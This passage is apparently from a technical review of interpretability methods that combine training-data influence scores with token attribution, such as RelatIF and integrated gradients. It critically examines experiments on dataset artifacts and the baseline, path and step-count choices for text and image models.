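RelatIF with plain gradients found the rating for 98 of the 100 reviews, compared with 78 for the best method that used only the test review. RelatIF never found it when all tokens had equal scores, so the token scores helped. But combining RelatIF with integrated gradients did no better than applying integrated gradients to the test review, which is much simpler. The best result, 99, came from nearest neighbours and the bag-of-words classifier, which use neither influence nor token scores.

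Integrated gradients did much worse than plain gradients with both rankings, even though it was the better method on the test reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They also do not report the baseline or the number of integration steps, both of which can change the scores, so the result is weak evidence of how well a carefully configured version would do.

The plain-gradient scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers scored each token by averaging the gradient over the coordinates of its embedding. This average measures the effect of adding the same small amount to every coordinate, which doesn't correspond to removing the word or making it stronger. Gradient times input at least measures the effect of scaling the word's embedding. The plain-gradient scores can still pick out ratings, but their size is a poor measure of a rating's influence.

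Simpler statistics can find this artifact too. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. It was calculated on the training data without any model, and its top five words included one number. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the hit rates, because the other methods had an advantage: their test reviews all contained a rating. However, a correlation in the data does not show that the model uses it.

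### Word overlap between sentences

The second experiment concerned natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). In the MNLI training data, hypotheses that repeat the premise's words are more often entailed, so a model can learn to look for repetition. The HANS test set is designed to expose this reliance on repetition with pairs such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall", where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. Highlighting words in such a test pair doesn't reveal the pattern, because all the hypothesis's words overlap with the premise. Most training pairs also contain words that don't overlap, so highlighting only the shared ones could reveal it.

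Han and colleagues had already looked for this artifact using influence alone. They plotted the share of overlapping words in each training pair against the pair's standardised influence s, and fitted the curve

overlap ≈ a·s² + b·s + c

A positive *a* means that overlap is greater at the helpful and harmful ends of the ranking than in the middle. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for HANS pairs, whether or not the model predicted entailment, and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. Adding "not" to the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs lowered the coefficient for overlap from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and raised the one for negation from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The measure therefore changes with the content of the test pair, but someone has to suspect overlap or negation before measuring it.

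Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined the pairs it misclassified as entailment in a sample of 1,000 from HANS. Integrated gradients beat plain gradients by 9.3 points with nearest neighbours but by only 1.6 with RelatIF, and the smaller lead could easily be sampling error. Scoring all tokens equally gave 32.0% with RelatIF, so the token scores added at most 7.5 points. Without an equal-score result for nearest neighbours, it is hard to tell how much of the 80.9% came from the token scores and how much from retrieving pairs with many shared words.

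An earlier experiment on the same artifact offers a clue. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared ways of ranking training examples, the top-ranked pairs had an average overlap of 56% with nearest neighbours and 55% with RelatIF, against 40% for random pairs. If the two rankings retrieved similar amounts of overlap here too, most of the gap between them must lie in the token scores. One possible reason is that the nearest-neighbour score is simply

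−‖f(test) − f(z)‖²

where f is the model's internal representation of a text. It contains no training error, so a token can't lower the score by making the training example easier to fit, as "8/10" did in the worked example. This explanation assumes that the researchers differentiated the similarity score and not the class output. It also doesn't explain the film reviews, on which RelatIF did better than nearest neighbours with both kinds of gradient.

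After these two experiments, the researchers used integrated gradients for test texts and RelatIF with plain gradients for training texts. The two searches for new artifacts below and the user study do not test integrated gradients on training examples.

### Looking for new artifacts

Ratings and word overlap were already known patterns, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for a new one. They trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets from a dataset that labels each tweet as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that such classifiers give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. The researchers found nothing unusual when they read the influential tweets in full. They then pooled the token scores for misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a list of hate-speech terms.

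Scoring the test tweets produced the tokens ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&", while scoring the influential training tweets produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check both lists, the researchers masked each token in the tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "is" 12.5%, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "trash" 5.0%. Masking a random token changed 1.8%.

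The model seems to react to these tokens, but the check doesn't show that searching training tweets finds them better than searching test tweets. The six tokens from the test tweets changed 11.2% of predictions on average, and the six from the training tweets changed 13.8%. Without "white", the average for the training tokens falls to 9.8%. "White" and "trash" may also come from a genuine insult, in which case they aren't artifacts. None of the tokens is specific to African-American English, so the search did not explain the bias that prompted it.

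The control could also be fairer. A tweet may contain several copies of "you" or "!". If the researchers masked every copy, they removed more of the tweet than when they masked one random token.

#### The wording of yes/no questions

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at questions their model got wrong and noticed that the most influential training questions often had the same form. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?"

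The follow-up used the bag-of-words classifier with test questions that contained "same". For each question, the classifier separated the ten most influential training examples from the ten least influential. For half of the questions, "same" was among the ten words with the highest weights. The twenty examples contain far more than twenty distinct words, so many different sets of weights would separate them perfectly. A word's ranking for a single question is therefore unreliable, but the repetition across questions is more persuasive.

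They then rewrote the test questions in two ways. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, so no answer should change, but 10% did. Changing the original question to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should change, but only 23% did.

The second result shows that the model often fails to follow the meaning of the question. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on the exact wording, because a model that ignored the wording would also keep its answers. The 10% is better evidence of that dependence, but it isn't compared with the effect of harmlessly rewording other questions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also note that the question form does not correlate with a particular answer, so it does not fit their definition of an artifact.

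### The user study

These case studies depend on what experienced researchers noticed in their own data. To test whether other people could use the method, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students worked in language processing and machine learning and came from the researchers' own institutions.

The training reviews contained three kinds of planted artifact. For the first, six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" and "bizarre", were inserted into positive reviews. For the second, the names in positive reviews were replaced with six common first names. For the third, male pronouns were left only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test reviews, these words were not associated with either label, so a model that relied on them made mistakes.

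Each student did three tasks, with a different kind of artifact and a different explanation method in each. A task showed ten misclassified reviews, and the student could also type in new texts to see what the model predicted. The averages were as follows:

| Explanation shown | Artifacts identified (%) | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelatIF only | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
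| RelatIF with plain gradients | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only the influential reviews gave up early. This supports the original argument for highlighting tokens.

The combined method's lead over integrated gradients is much less certain. There were only nine students, so one student going from finding nothing to finding everything would change a method's average by 11 points, and the lead is only about 15 points. The researchers paired methods with kinds of artifact at random, so one method may have been paired with more of the easier ones. The students also spent longer and tried more inputs with the combined method. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that using highlighted training words requires more interaction, but the extra attempts may have helped the students find the artifacts.

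### Choosing the right test and training examples

All of these methods need a validation set, a requirement that Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the biggest caveat to their approach. Every test review in the IMDB experiment contained a rating, and HANS was designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Someone who could assemble such a set would already have a good idea of the artifact. The tweet experiment came closer to a real search because it used an ordinary sample and focused on the model's errors. But if an artifact predicts the label equally well in the training and validation sets, relying on it produces correct answers, so the errors won't reveal it.

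In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts. Feature attribution and rankings of training examples were ineffective at revealing an unknown artifact, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on an artifact. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown artifacts. Adebayo and colleagues tested the two kinds of explanation separately, so their result doesn't rule out that combining them could work, but it makes the small user study a weak basis for confidence.

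The choice of training examples matters just as much. A nearest-neighbour score ignores labels, so a review that ends "8/10" but is mislabelled negative could be the closest neighbour of a positive test review, even though training on it would harm the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may not reflect influence at all, and they found only a modest correlation between similarity and influence rankings.

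Even so, neighbours can affect a prediction. In the same comparison, the researchers removed the 500 top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test sentences and retrained the model. On film-review sentences, the probability of the original prediction fell by an average of 0.540 with nearest neighbours, 0.537 with RelatIF and 0.021 with random removals. On MNLI, it fell by 0.266 with nearest neighbours, 0.347 with RelatIF and 0.029 with random removals. Nearest neighbours may be a reasonable way to shortlist examples, but highlighting tokens in a neighbour shows why the two texts are similar, which may not be why the training text affected the prediction.

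Genuinely influential examples may not contain the artifact either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled subsets of data and tested whether the texts ranked as influential had properties relevant to a linguistic pattern or a fact. On average they did, but some relevant texts did not have the target property directly. Token counts will miss that kind of influence because they depend on the same words recurring across the influential examples.

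### Training-feature attribution for images

Image classifiers offer an easier test, because researchers can plant an artifact at a known position and measure how much of a heatmap falls on it. An early method of this kind was DualView. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, replace a network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. The contribution of training image i is

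cᵢ × f(xᵢ) · f(test)

where f is the list of features entering the last layer and cᵢ is a fixed coefficient. The dot product is a sum over features, so each feature gets its own share. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation then passes these shares back to the pixels of both images. For a slanted 9 that a model mistook for a 3, the heatmaps matched parts of the 9 to the three horizontal strokes of 3s in the training set. Because cᵢ stays fixed, the sign problem caused by the training error does not arise. But the heatmaps explain the replacement classifier, which may differ from the original network.

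Yolcu and colleagues also tested whether different rankings could retrieve a planted artifact. They added a fixed change to some training images of one class, then examined test images that had the same change and were misclassified as that class. For these test images, DualView ranked a changed training image first 75.8% of the time on handwritten digits and 43.0% of the time on colour images. Influence functions over the last layer never did, while random choice would succeed about 3% of the time. Highlighting parts of the top-ranked examples cannot reveal the artifact if those examples do not contain it.

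Bacha and George take the cosine between the training and test gradients and differentiate it with respect to the pixels of the training image. The raw maps are noisy, so they use SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the training image many times and averages the resulting gradients. SmoothGrad needs no baseline, but unlike integrated gradients it does not satisfy completeness.

The maps can help explain an error. When a network misclassified a sheep as a dog, the most harmful training images included a dalmatian and a photograph of a dog with a sheep, in which the map highlighted the dog.

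#### Checking the highlighted pixels

To test the maps, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and set aside the rest. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful of the set-aside images. They then blanked out all but the highest-scoring pixels in each, took one training step on what remained, and measured the change in the test loss.

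A training step on an image reduced to its highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078 on average, while a step on a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear with up to 60% of the image kept, but not with 70%. This experiment directly tests whether the highlighted parts matter for training, which the text experiments did not. However, the 1,000 pairs come from only 50 test images, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. A step on the whole image lowered the loss by 0.218, more than a step on any reduced version, so the lower-scoring pixels also contributed.

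#### An artifact missing from the test image

Feature attribution on a test input can't reveal a feature that appears only in the training data. In another experiment, Bacha and George tested this case by putting a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep, but not in those of cows or in any test image. The network learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square.

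Bacha and George then varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in a three-class subset of CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the network mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in harmful training images fell inside the patch. The maps therefore tracked how strongly the network relied on the artifact. The measurement used only five test images for each share and ten training images for each test image, and the researchers already knew where the patch was. A patch in a fixed position is also much easier to recognise than most artifacts in text, where the same idea can appear in different words and places.

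### Later work on text

Since then, work on text has mostly improved the scores for individual training texts and has rarely counted patterns across a dataset. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, for example, the highlighted tokens in a stylistic example emphasise first-person narration, but the reader has to recognise that pattern unaided.

Some of the newer scores would be easier to combine across a dataset than the top tokens of film reviews. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) expresses the influence of a training document on a generated one as a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each document. Adding up a word's scores across the training data would take into account the size and sign of each score. Counting top tokens discards both, along with all lower-ranked tokens.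 The total would still leave out a word's role as context.

Other researchers group tokens into concepts before anyone inspects the tokens. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the sparse-autoencoder method of Yu and colleagues to models that process images and text together. They train the autoencoder so that the same feature responds to a phrase and to the matching region of an image. They then split a training example's influence among the features and add up each feature's scores over the words of a phrase or the patches of a region. For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the main features in the influential training examples corresponded to medicine, bottles and the wooden surface underneath.

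To check the features, Yao and colleagues switched off the 256 most influential ones in a model that answers questions about images. This changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% when they switched off the most active features. They also removed the image from the test example and recalculated influence. The ranking of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80 across six combinations of model and dataset, but the ranking of training examples largely reversed, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56. A pattern expressed in features may therefore be more stable than a list of influential examples. But switching off features, like masking tweets, tests what the trained model uses. Yao and colleagues leave stronger checks, which would compare their results with retraining, to future work.

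## How the baseline, the path and the step count change integrated gradients

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than plain gradients on training reviews, but it is hard to tell whether the method or its settings caused this without knowing the baseline and number of integration points they used. To apply integrated gradients to text, one must choose a baseline, a path from the baseline to the text, the points on that path at which to compute gradients, and a way to reduce each token's vector of scores to a single score. Each choice can change which tokens score highest, even if the model, the text and the number being explained stay the same.

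### Choosing a baseline

The score for each coordinate includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any coordinate that matches the baseline scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts health risks from measurements such as blood sugar. A user might set every measurement in the baseline to zero to represent missing information, but a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal. If a patient had that level, the model might correctly predict a high risk because of it, yet integrated gradients would give blood sugar no credit. Similarly, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero even when they make up the object in the picture.

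Choosing a baseline is difficult because integrated gradients borrows the idea of a missing input from cooperative game theory, where a player can be absent from a group. A neural network needs a value in every input position, so the user has to choose one to represent absence, and the model may process that value as something else.

Text models can use several baselines, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. A token whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of zero, but real words rarely have an all-zero embedding. However, the model isn't normally trained on sequences of zero vectors, so its output for one may be arbitrary. If a classifier gives the zero baseline a 0.9 probability of being a positive review and gives the real review 0.95, the token scores add up to only 0.05, so it helps to check the model's output on the baseline before reading the scores.

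Padding tokens fill out short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Models normally skip the padded positions. When padding is used as the baseline, however, the model has to process it like any other token, which it has had little or no training to do.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token as a baseline because models such as BERT learn to fill in masks during pre-training. But a mask represents a hidden word for the model to predict, which is different from having no word there. BERT's pre-training also masked only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a review made up entirely of masks is still an unusual input. Most autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no mask token.

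The average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary has a typical value in every coordinate, but it may not be close to any word's embedding. Using it as the baseline also makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ smaller for tokens whose embeddings are near the average, however important those tokens are to the model.

#### Averaging over several baselines

Another option is to draw many baselines from a distribution D and average the scores. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version known as expected gradients, which draws a new baseline x′ and a new position α on the path for each gradient:

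EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each draw requires one gradient computation, so 100 draws take about as much compute as 100 points on the path from a single baseline. The scores add up to the difference between F(x) and the average output over the baselines.

Averaging the scores from several baselines is different from using the average baseline. For F(x) = x² and an input of 2, baselines of −1 and 1 each give a score of 4 − 1 = 3, so the average score is 3. The average baseline is 0, which gives a score of 4.

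For a film review, the baselines could be other reviews cut to the same length. The scores would then show how the review differs from a typical one, which is easier to interpret than a difference from zero vectors. But the path would blend the words of two unrelated reviews position by position. The user would also still have to choose the distribution of baselines, so the baseline problem would remain largely unsolved.

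### Points between words

On a straight path from zero, the halfway point for "good" is half the embedding of "good", which need not be close to the embedding of any word. Integrated gradients relies on the model's gradients at such points. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure how far a path strays from real words:

WAE = (1/m) Σₖ minᵥ ‖wᵏ − v‖

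Here wᵏ is the k-th point on the path for a word, and v ranges over the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The word-approximation error (WAE) is the average distance from each path point to the nearest real word's embedding.

To reduce this distance, they replace the straight line with a path that passes close to other words. Starting from the word in the text, with a padding token as the baseline, their method repeats two steps:

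1. Choose an anchor word from the current word's nearest neighbours in embedding space. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that step 2 will have to change least. The "max-count" version picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already between the current word and the baseline.
2. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between the current word and the baseline. Set each of the others to the current word's value moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline. The result is the next point on the path, and the anchor becomes the current word.

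For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 for the current word and 0 for the baseline, and m is 10. An anchor value of 0.6 stays the same, while one of 1.3 becomes 0.9. This adjustment keeps every coordinate moving in one direction.

Sanyal and Ren compared the two kinds of path on sentiment classifiers by removing the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall suggests that the scores found words the model relied on. The table shows the average fall for ordinary integrated gradients, followed by the greedy version:

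| Model | SST2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) | Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.248 → 0.310 | 0.182 → 0.319 | 0.208 → 0.257 |
| BERT | 0.237 → 0.292 | 0.107 → 0.221 | 0.203 → 0.267 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 → 0.218 | 0.226 → 0.198 | 0.149 → 0.148 |

Sanyal and Ren also measured how much replacing the top words with padding changed the log-probability, and the effect of keeping only the top words. Over all three measures, the greedy version beat ordinary integrated gradients in 22 of 27 comparisons. They report that their method beat every other method on all the measures in eight of the nine settings, but their own figures don't quite support this, because gradient times input did better on all three datasets with BERT when the model kept only the top words.

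The results for RoBERTa also cast doubt on the explanation. Its straight paths were furthest from real words, with an error of about 0.7 compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the other models, so it should have gained the most from a path closer to words. The new path cut the error by about 30% but made the fall in probability slightly smaller on all three datasets. The max-count version stayed closer to real words than the greedy version in every setting, but did worse on average. Being close to words may help, but it doesn't seem to be the main factor in how well a path works.

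Keeping the path near words also makes the integral harder to compute accurately. Completeness holds for the integral along a continuous path, and approximating that integral well requires small steps. Words are separate points in embedding space, so a path that visits only words takes large steps. Adding points between them makes the steps smaller, but those points don't correspond to any text.

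*Sequential Integrated Gradients* points out that a path through real words can also change the meaning of the text. The neighbours of "good" may include "bad", since the two words occur in similar sentences. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another non-linear path close to real words in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. They report better results than existing methods on almost all of the same measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

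### Changing words in a different order

The straight path moves every word away from the baseline at the same rate. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* instead takes one word at a time, moving it from the mask to its real embedding while the rest of the sentence stays intact. Most of the text therefore remains readable at every point. However, because only one word moves, completeness applies to that word alone. Summing its coordinates gives

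F(x) − F(x with that word masked)

which is the effect of masking the word. Two forward passes give the same number exactly, without gradients or an integral. The sequential method only adds something if the user wants the separate coordinates or reduces them in another way, such as by taking their norm.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) moves the features with the smallest gradients first at each stage, leaving the most important ones until later. In a photograph of a flower pot, this path produced less noise outside the pot than the straight path did.

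The worked example of influence shows how much the order can matter. The training review contains "great", "8/10" and "the", the test review contains only "8/10", and the baseline is an empty review. "The" scores zero on every path. The other two words score as follows:

| Path from the empty review | great | 8/10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" first, then "8/10" | 0 | +0.0057 | +0.0057 |
| both together, in a straight line | −0.0067 | +0.0123 | +0.0057 |
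| "8/10" first, then "great" | −0.0086 | +0.0142 | +0.0057 |

Adding "great" first has no effect, because the two reviews don't yet share a word and the influence is still zero. Adding it last reduces the influence, because the rating is already there and "great" makes the review easier to fit. In its simplest form, the guided path would add "great" first, because at the empty review the gradient for "great" is zero and the gradient for the rating is not. The heatmap would look cleaner but hide that "great" reduces the influence of the finished review. All three paths have the same baseline and satisfy completeness exactly, so checking the total doesn't help choose between them.

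### Saturation and the number of points

A model's output often changes quickly near the baseline and then levels off, which is known as saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this for an image classifier, whose output for the correct class rises early on the path and hardly changes near the end. Integrated gradients captures the early rise only if enough points fall in that part of the path.

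Suppose the log-odds of a class rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 10 at the full text. The probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, with half of the rise in the first 11% of the path and 90% in the first 29%. Most of the attribution therefore comes from embeddings still close to the baseline, which look least like the real text. Saturation and unnatural inputs thus reinforce each other.

The placement of the points can matter more than their number. Five points at the ends of equal intervals recover only 0.25 of the 0.5 total rise in probability, because they skip the steep section at the start. Five midpoints recover 0.499. For a linear classifier, using the end points halves every token's score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability would remove the problem, because the slope would be constant.

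Influence scores are less forgiving, because the slope for each word changes differently along the path. The worked example, with an exact total of 0.0057, gives the following:

| Points on the path | great | 8/10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, at the ends of the intervals | −0.0071 | +0.0063 | −0.0007 |
| 20, at the ends of the intervals | −0.0068 | +0.0107 | +0.0039 |
| 5, at the midpoints | −0.0067 | +0.0121 | +0.0053 |
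| exact integral | −0.0067 | +0.0123 | +0.0057 |

With five points at the ends of the intervals, the total has the wrong sign and "great" appears to matter more than the rating. Five midpoints are more accurate than twenty endpoints and take a quarter of the computation.

#### What the completeness gap can detect

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′). *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output, and uses 500 points for its images. This comparison would reveal the errors in the table above, but not a poor baseline, since completeness held in the worked example even when a different baseline reversed the sign of the rating's score.

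A small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are accurate either. If the approximation makes one token's score 0.1 too high and another's 0.1 too low, the errors cancel in the total. A better test is to double the number of points and check how much each token's score changes.

The gap can also be misleading when large positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores are +0.50 and −0.49, with a true total of 0.01. An error of 0.01 is as large as the total but only about 1% of the sum of the absolute scores. The 1% figure better indicates how much the error could affect the heatmap.

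### Reducing a vector to a token score

Sums and norms can differ more when the embedding has more coordinates. If one token has 768 coordinate scores of +0.01 and another has 768 scores that are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, both have a norm of 0.28. The first token's scores sum to 7.68, while the second's typically sum to about 0.28 in either direction.

Norms ignore signs, so the highest-ranked tokens can include some that oppose the output. Removing these raises the output, while removing tokens that support it lowers it, so norms can make the method look worse in tests that remove the highest-ranked tokens. Whether to use a norm depends on whether the reader wants to find tokens that have any effect or only those that raise the output.

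### Tests on large language models

Recent tests of integrated gradients on language models disagree. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method performs poorly on large language models, but *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) found it the most reliable of those compared.

#### A path from zero that favours early tokens

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text for which Llama 3.2 predicts the word "liberal". Gradients computed at the real text pointed to "Columbia" as the main reason. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave high scores to the first few tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

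To find out why, they plotted the gradients at different points on the path. About 1% of the way from zero, the gradients were large and fell roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Halfway along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The researchers attribute the concentration on early tokens to attention sinks. Many language models attend heavily to the first tokens of a text, whatever they are, and near the zero baseline there is little else in the input to affect the result.

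Another cause may be that Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention layer. If an embedding shrinks to a tenth of its size, the same small change to it can have up to ten times the effect. The rescaling alone would therefore make gradients large when the embedding is near zero. The model could also still identify the word from a shrunken embedding, until the embedding became too small for the rescaling to restore.

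Liu and colleagues then tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in 1,000 passages with either zeros or padding, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table gives their summary score for LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to use a whole passage to predict its last word. More negative scores are better.

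| Model | Integrated gradients, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | Integrated gradients, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

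Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input on the Llama models, whether the test replaced removed tokens with zeros or with padding. On the Qwen models, the two methods performed almost identically. On Gemma, integrated gradients did much worse with zeros, but this disadvantage disappeared with padding. On a translation task, integrated gradients beat gradient times input on the larger Gemma model by 1.34 to 1.17 with zeros, but not with padding. The test therefore has a baseline problem too, because its result can depend on what replaces the removed tokens.

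Padding isn't a neutral baseline either. Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so replacing words with padding puts end markers in the middle of the passage. This is the kind of marker Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it can act as an attention sink.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Integrating from zero made the scores worse on Llama and took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. On Qwen, it performed about as well as gradient times input, and it did better than the norm of the plain gradient on both tasks when zeros replaced the removed tokens. The researchers tried only one baseline, placed their 20 points at the ends of the intervals, and reduced the scores with a norm. Changing any of these might change the result. The plots that point to attention sinks come from a single example.

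#### Choosing tokens for steering

Nguyen and colleagues used token scores for a practical purpose, which was to steer a model towards truthful or harmless answers by adding a vector to its internal activations. They explained the difference

F(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(other answer | x)

and summed each token's coordinate scores, keeping the sign. For each of 50 examples, they then masked the three tokens that most favoured the preferred answer, and separately the three that most favoured the other one. The resulting changes in the activations determined the steering vector.

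On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the accuracy after steering depended on how they chose the tokens:

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Toxigen (toxicity) | FaithEval (use of context) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
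| integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Integrated gradients had the best average, but its lead over SmoothGrad was only 1.6 points, and SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. The figures cover one model and have no margins of error. Steering accuracy is also an indirect measure, because a token can produce a useful change in the activations without being the one the model relied on most.

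In a separate, more direct test of the scores, removing the tokens with the most negative scores increased the model's preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it. The signs were therefore informative on average, even with only five integration points.

#### A mask learned in training

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the baseline while training their model, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore words that mask tokens have replaced. Training divides each text into blocks and draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each one, so the model regularly sees blocks that are almost intact and blocks that are almost entirely masked.

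They use the mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients and sum the attributions over the embedding's coordinates. They argue that the model has learned to treat the mask as a position with no information, whereas an autoregressive model has never learned to treat zeros or padding that way. More generally, they consider a perturbation valid only if training has prepared the model for it, which is a better reason for choosing a baseline than convenience.

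Training with masks doesn't justify the whole path, however. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as passing through states the model was trained on, but training replaces whole tokens with masks, so the model has seen only the two ends of the path and never an embedding partway between a mask and a word.

It is also unclear what the integral adds to the method of Madsen and colleagues. They define a token's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces it, and they write their formula for the embedding of one token. If the other tokens stay fixed along the path, completeness makes the token's summed score equal to that change, which one extra forward pass would give exactly. If all the tokens change together, the scores add up to the difference from a fully masked text, but each token's score no longer matches the definition.

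#### Why the results differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | autoregressive, 1 to 4 billion parameters | autoregressive, 8 billion parameters | diffusion, 8 billion parameters |
| Explained number | score of the next token | preference between two answers | score of an output token |
| Baseline | zeros | zeros or a mask | mask learned in training |
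| Token score | norm | signed sum | signed sum |
| Support for the choice | removing the top tokens | accuracy after steering | how the model was trained |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the coordinate scores are combined into a token score. A norm would give more weight than a signed sum to early tokens whose large coordinate scores mostly cancel.

The studies also compared integrated gradients with different methods. Nguyen and colleagues used plain gradients and SmoothGrad, neither of which multiplies the gradient by the embedding. If they also summed the coordinates of those gradients, the sums are as hard to interpret as the averages that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the norm of the plain gradient, and they also included gradient times input. They therefore compared integrated gradients with stronger alternatives.

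### Choices for an influence score

None of these three studies used integrated gradients to explain an influence score. Doing so involves the same choices of baseline, path and step count, but some of the problems are worse because an influence score describes what the model would learn from a training example.

The baseline is now a blank training example, which can have more influence than the real one, as it did in the worked example with an intercept. In a language model, the blank text replaces the context but the real tokens remain as targets. The model then has to predict every word without readable context, so its loss and gradients are likely to be large. The token scores would mostly account for the real text being less influential than the blank one. For a classifier, one could average over baselines drawn from other training texts, preferably ones with the same label, because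 pairing a negative review with a positive label creates a mislabelled example, which tends to have a large influence.

Paths through real words have a similar weakness. Suppose the path from "great" to the baseline passes near "terrible", which has a weight of −1 in the worked example. A review containing "terrible" and "8/10" but labelled positive has an influence of 0.032, nearly six times that of the original review. The text at that point is more natural than a blend of embeddings, but with its positive label, the training example as a whole is less natural. Guided paths have a different problem. The order of the words would depend on the gradients of the influence score, and therefore on the test example, so two heatmaps of the same training text could differ partly because they were computed along different paths.

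A mask learned in training looks more promising, because a diffusion model trains on partly masked texts. But the training loss covers only the masked positions, so masking a token both removes it from the context and makes it a target. A comparison meant to measure the token's role as context therefore has to keep the set of targets fixed.

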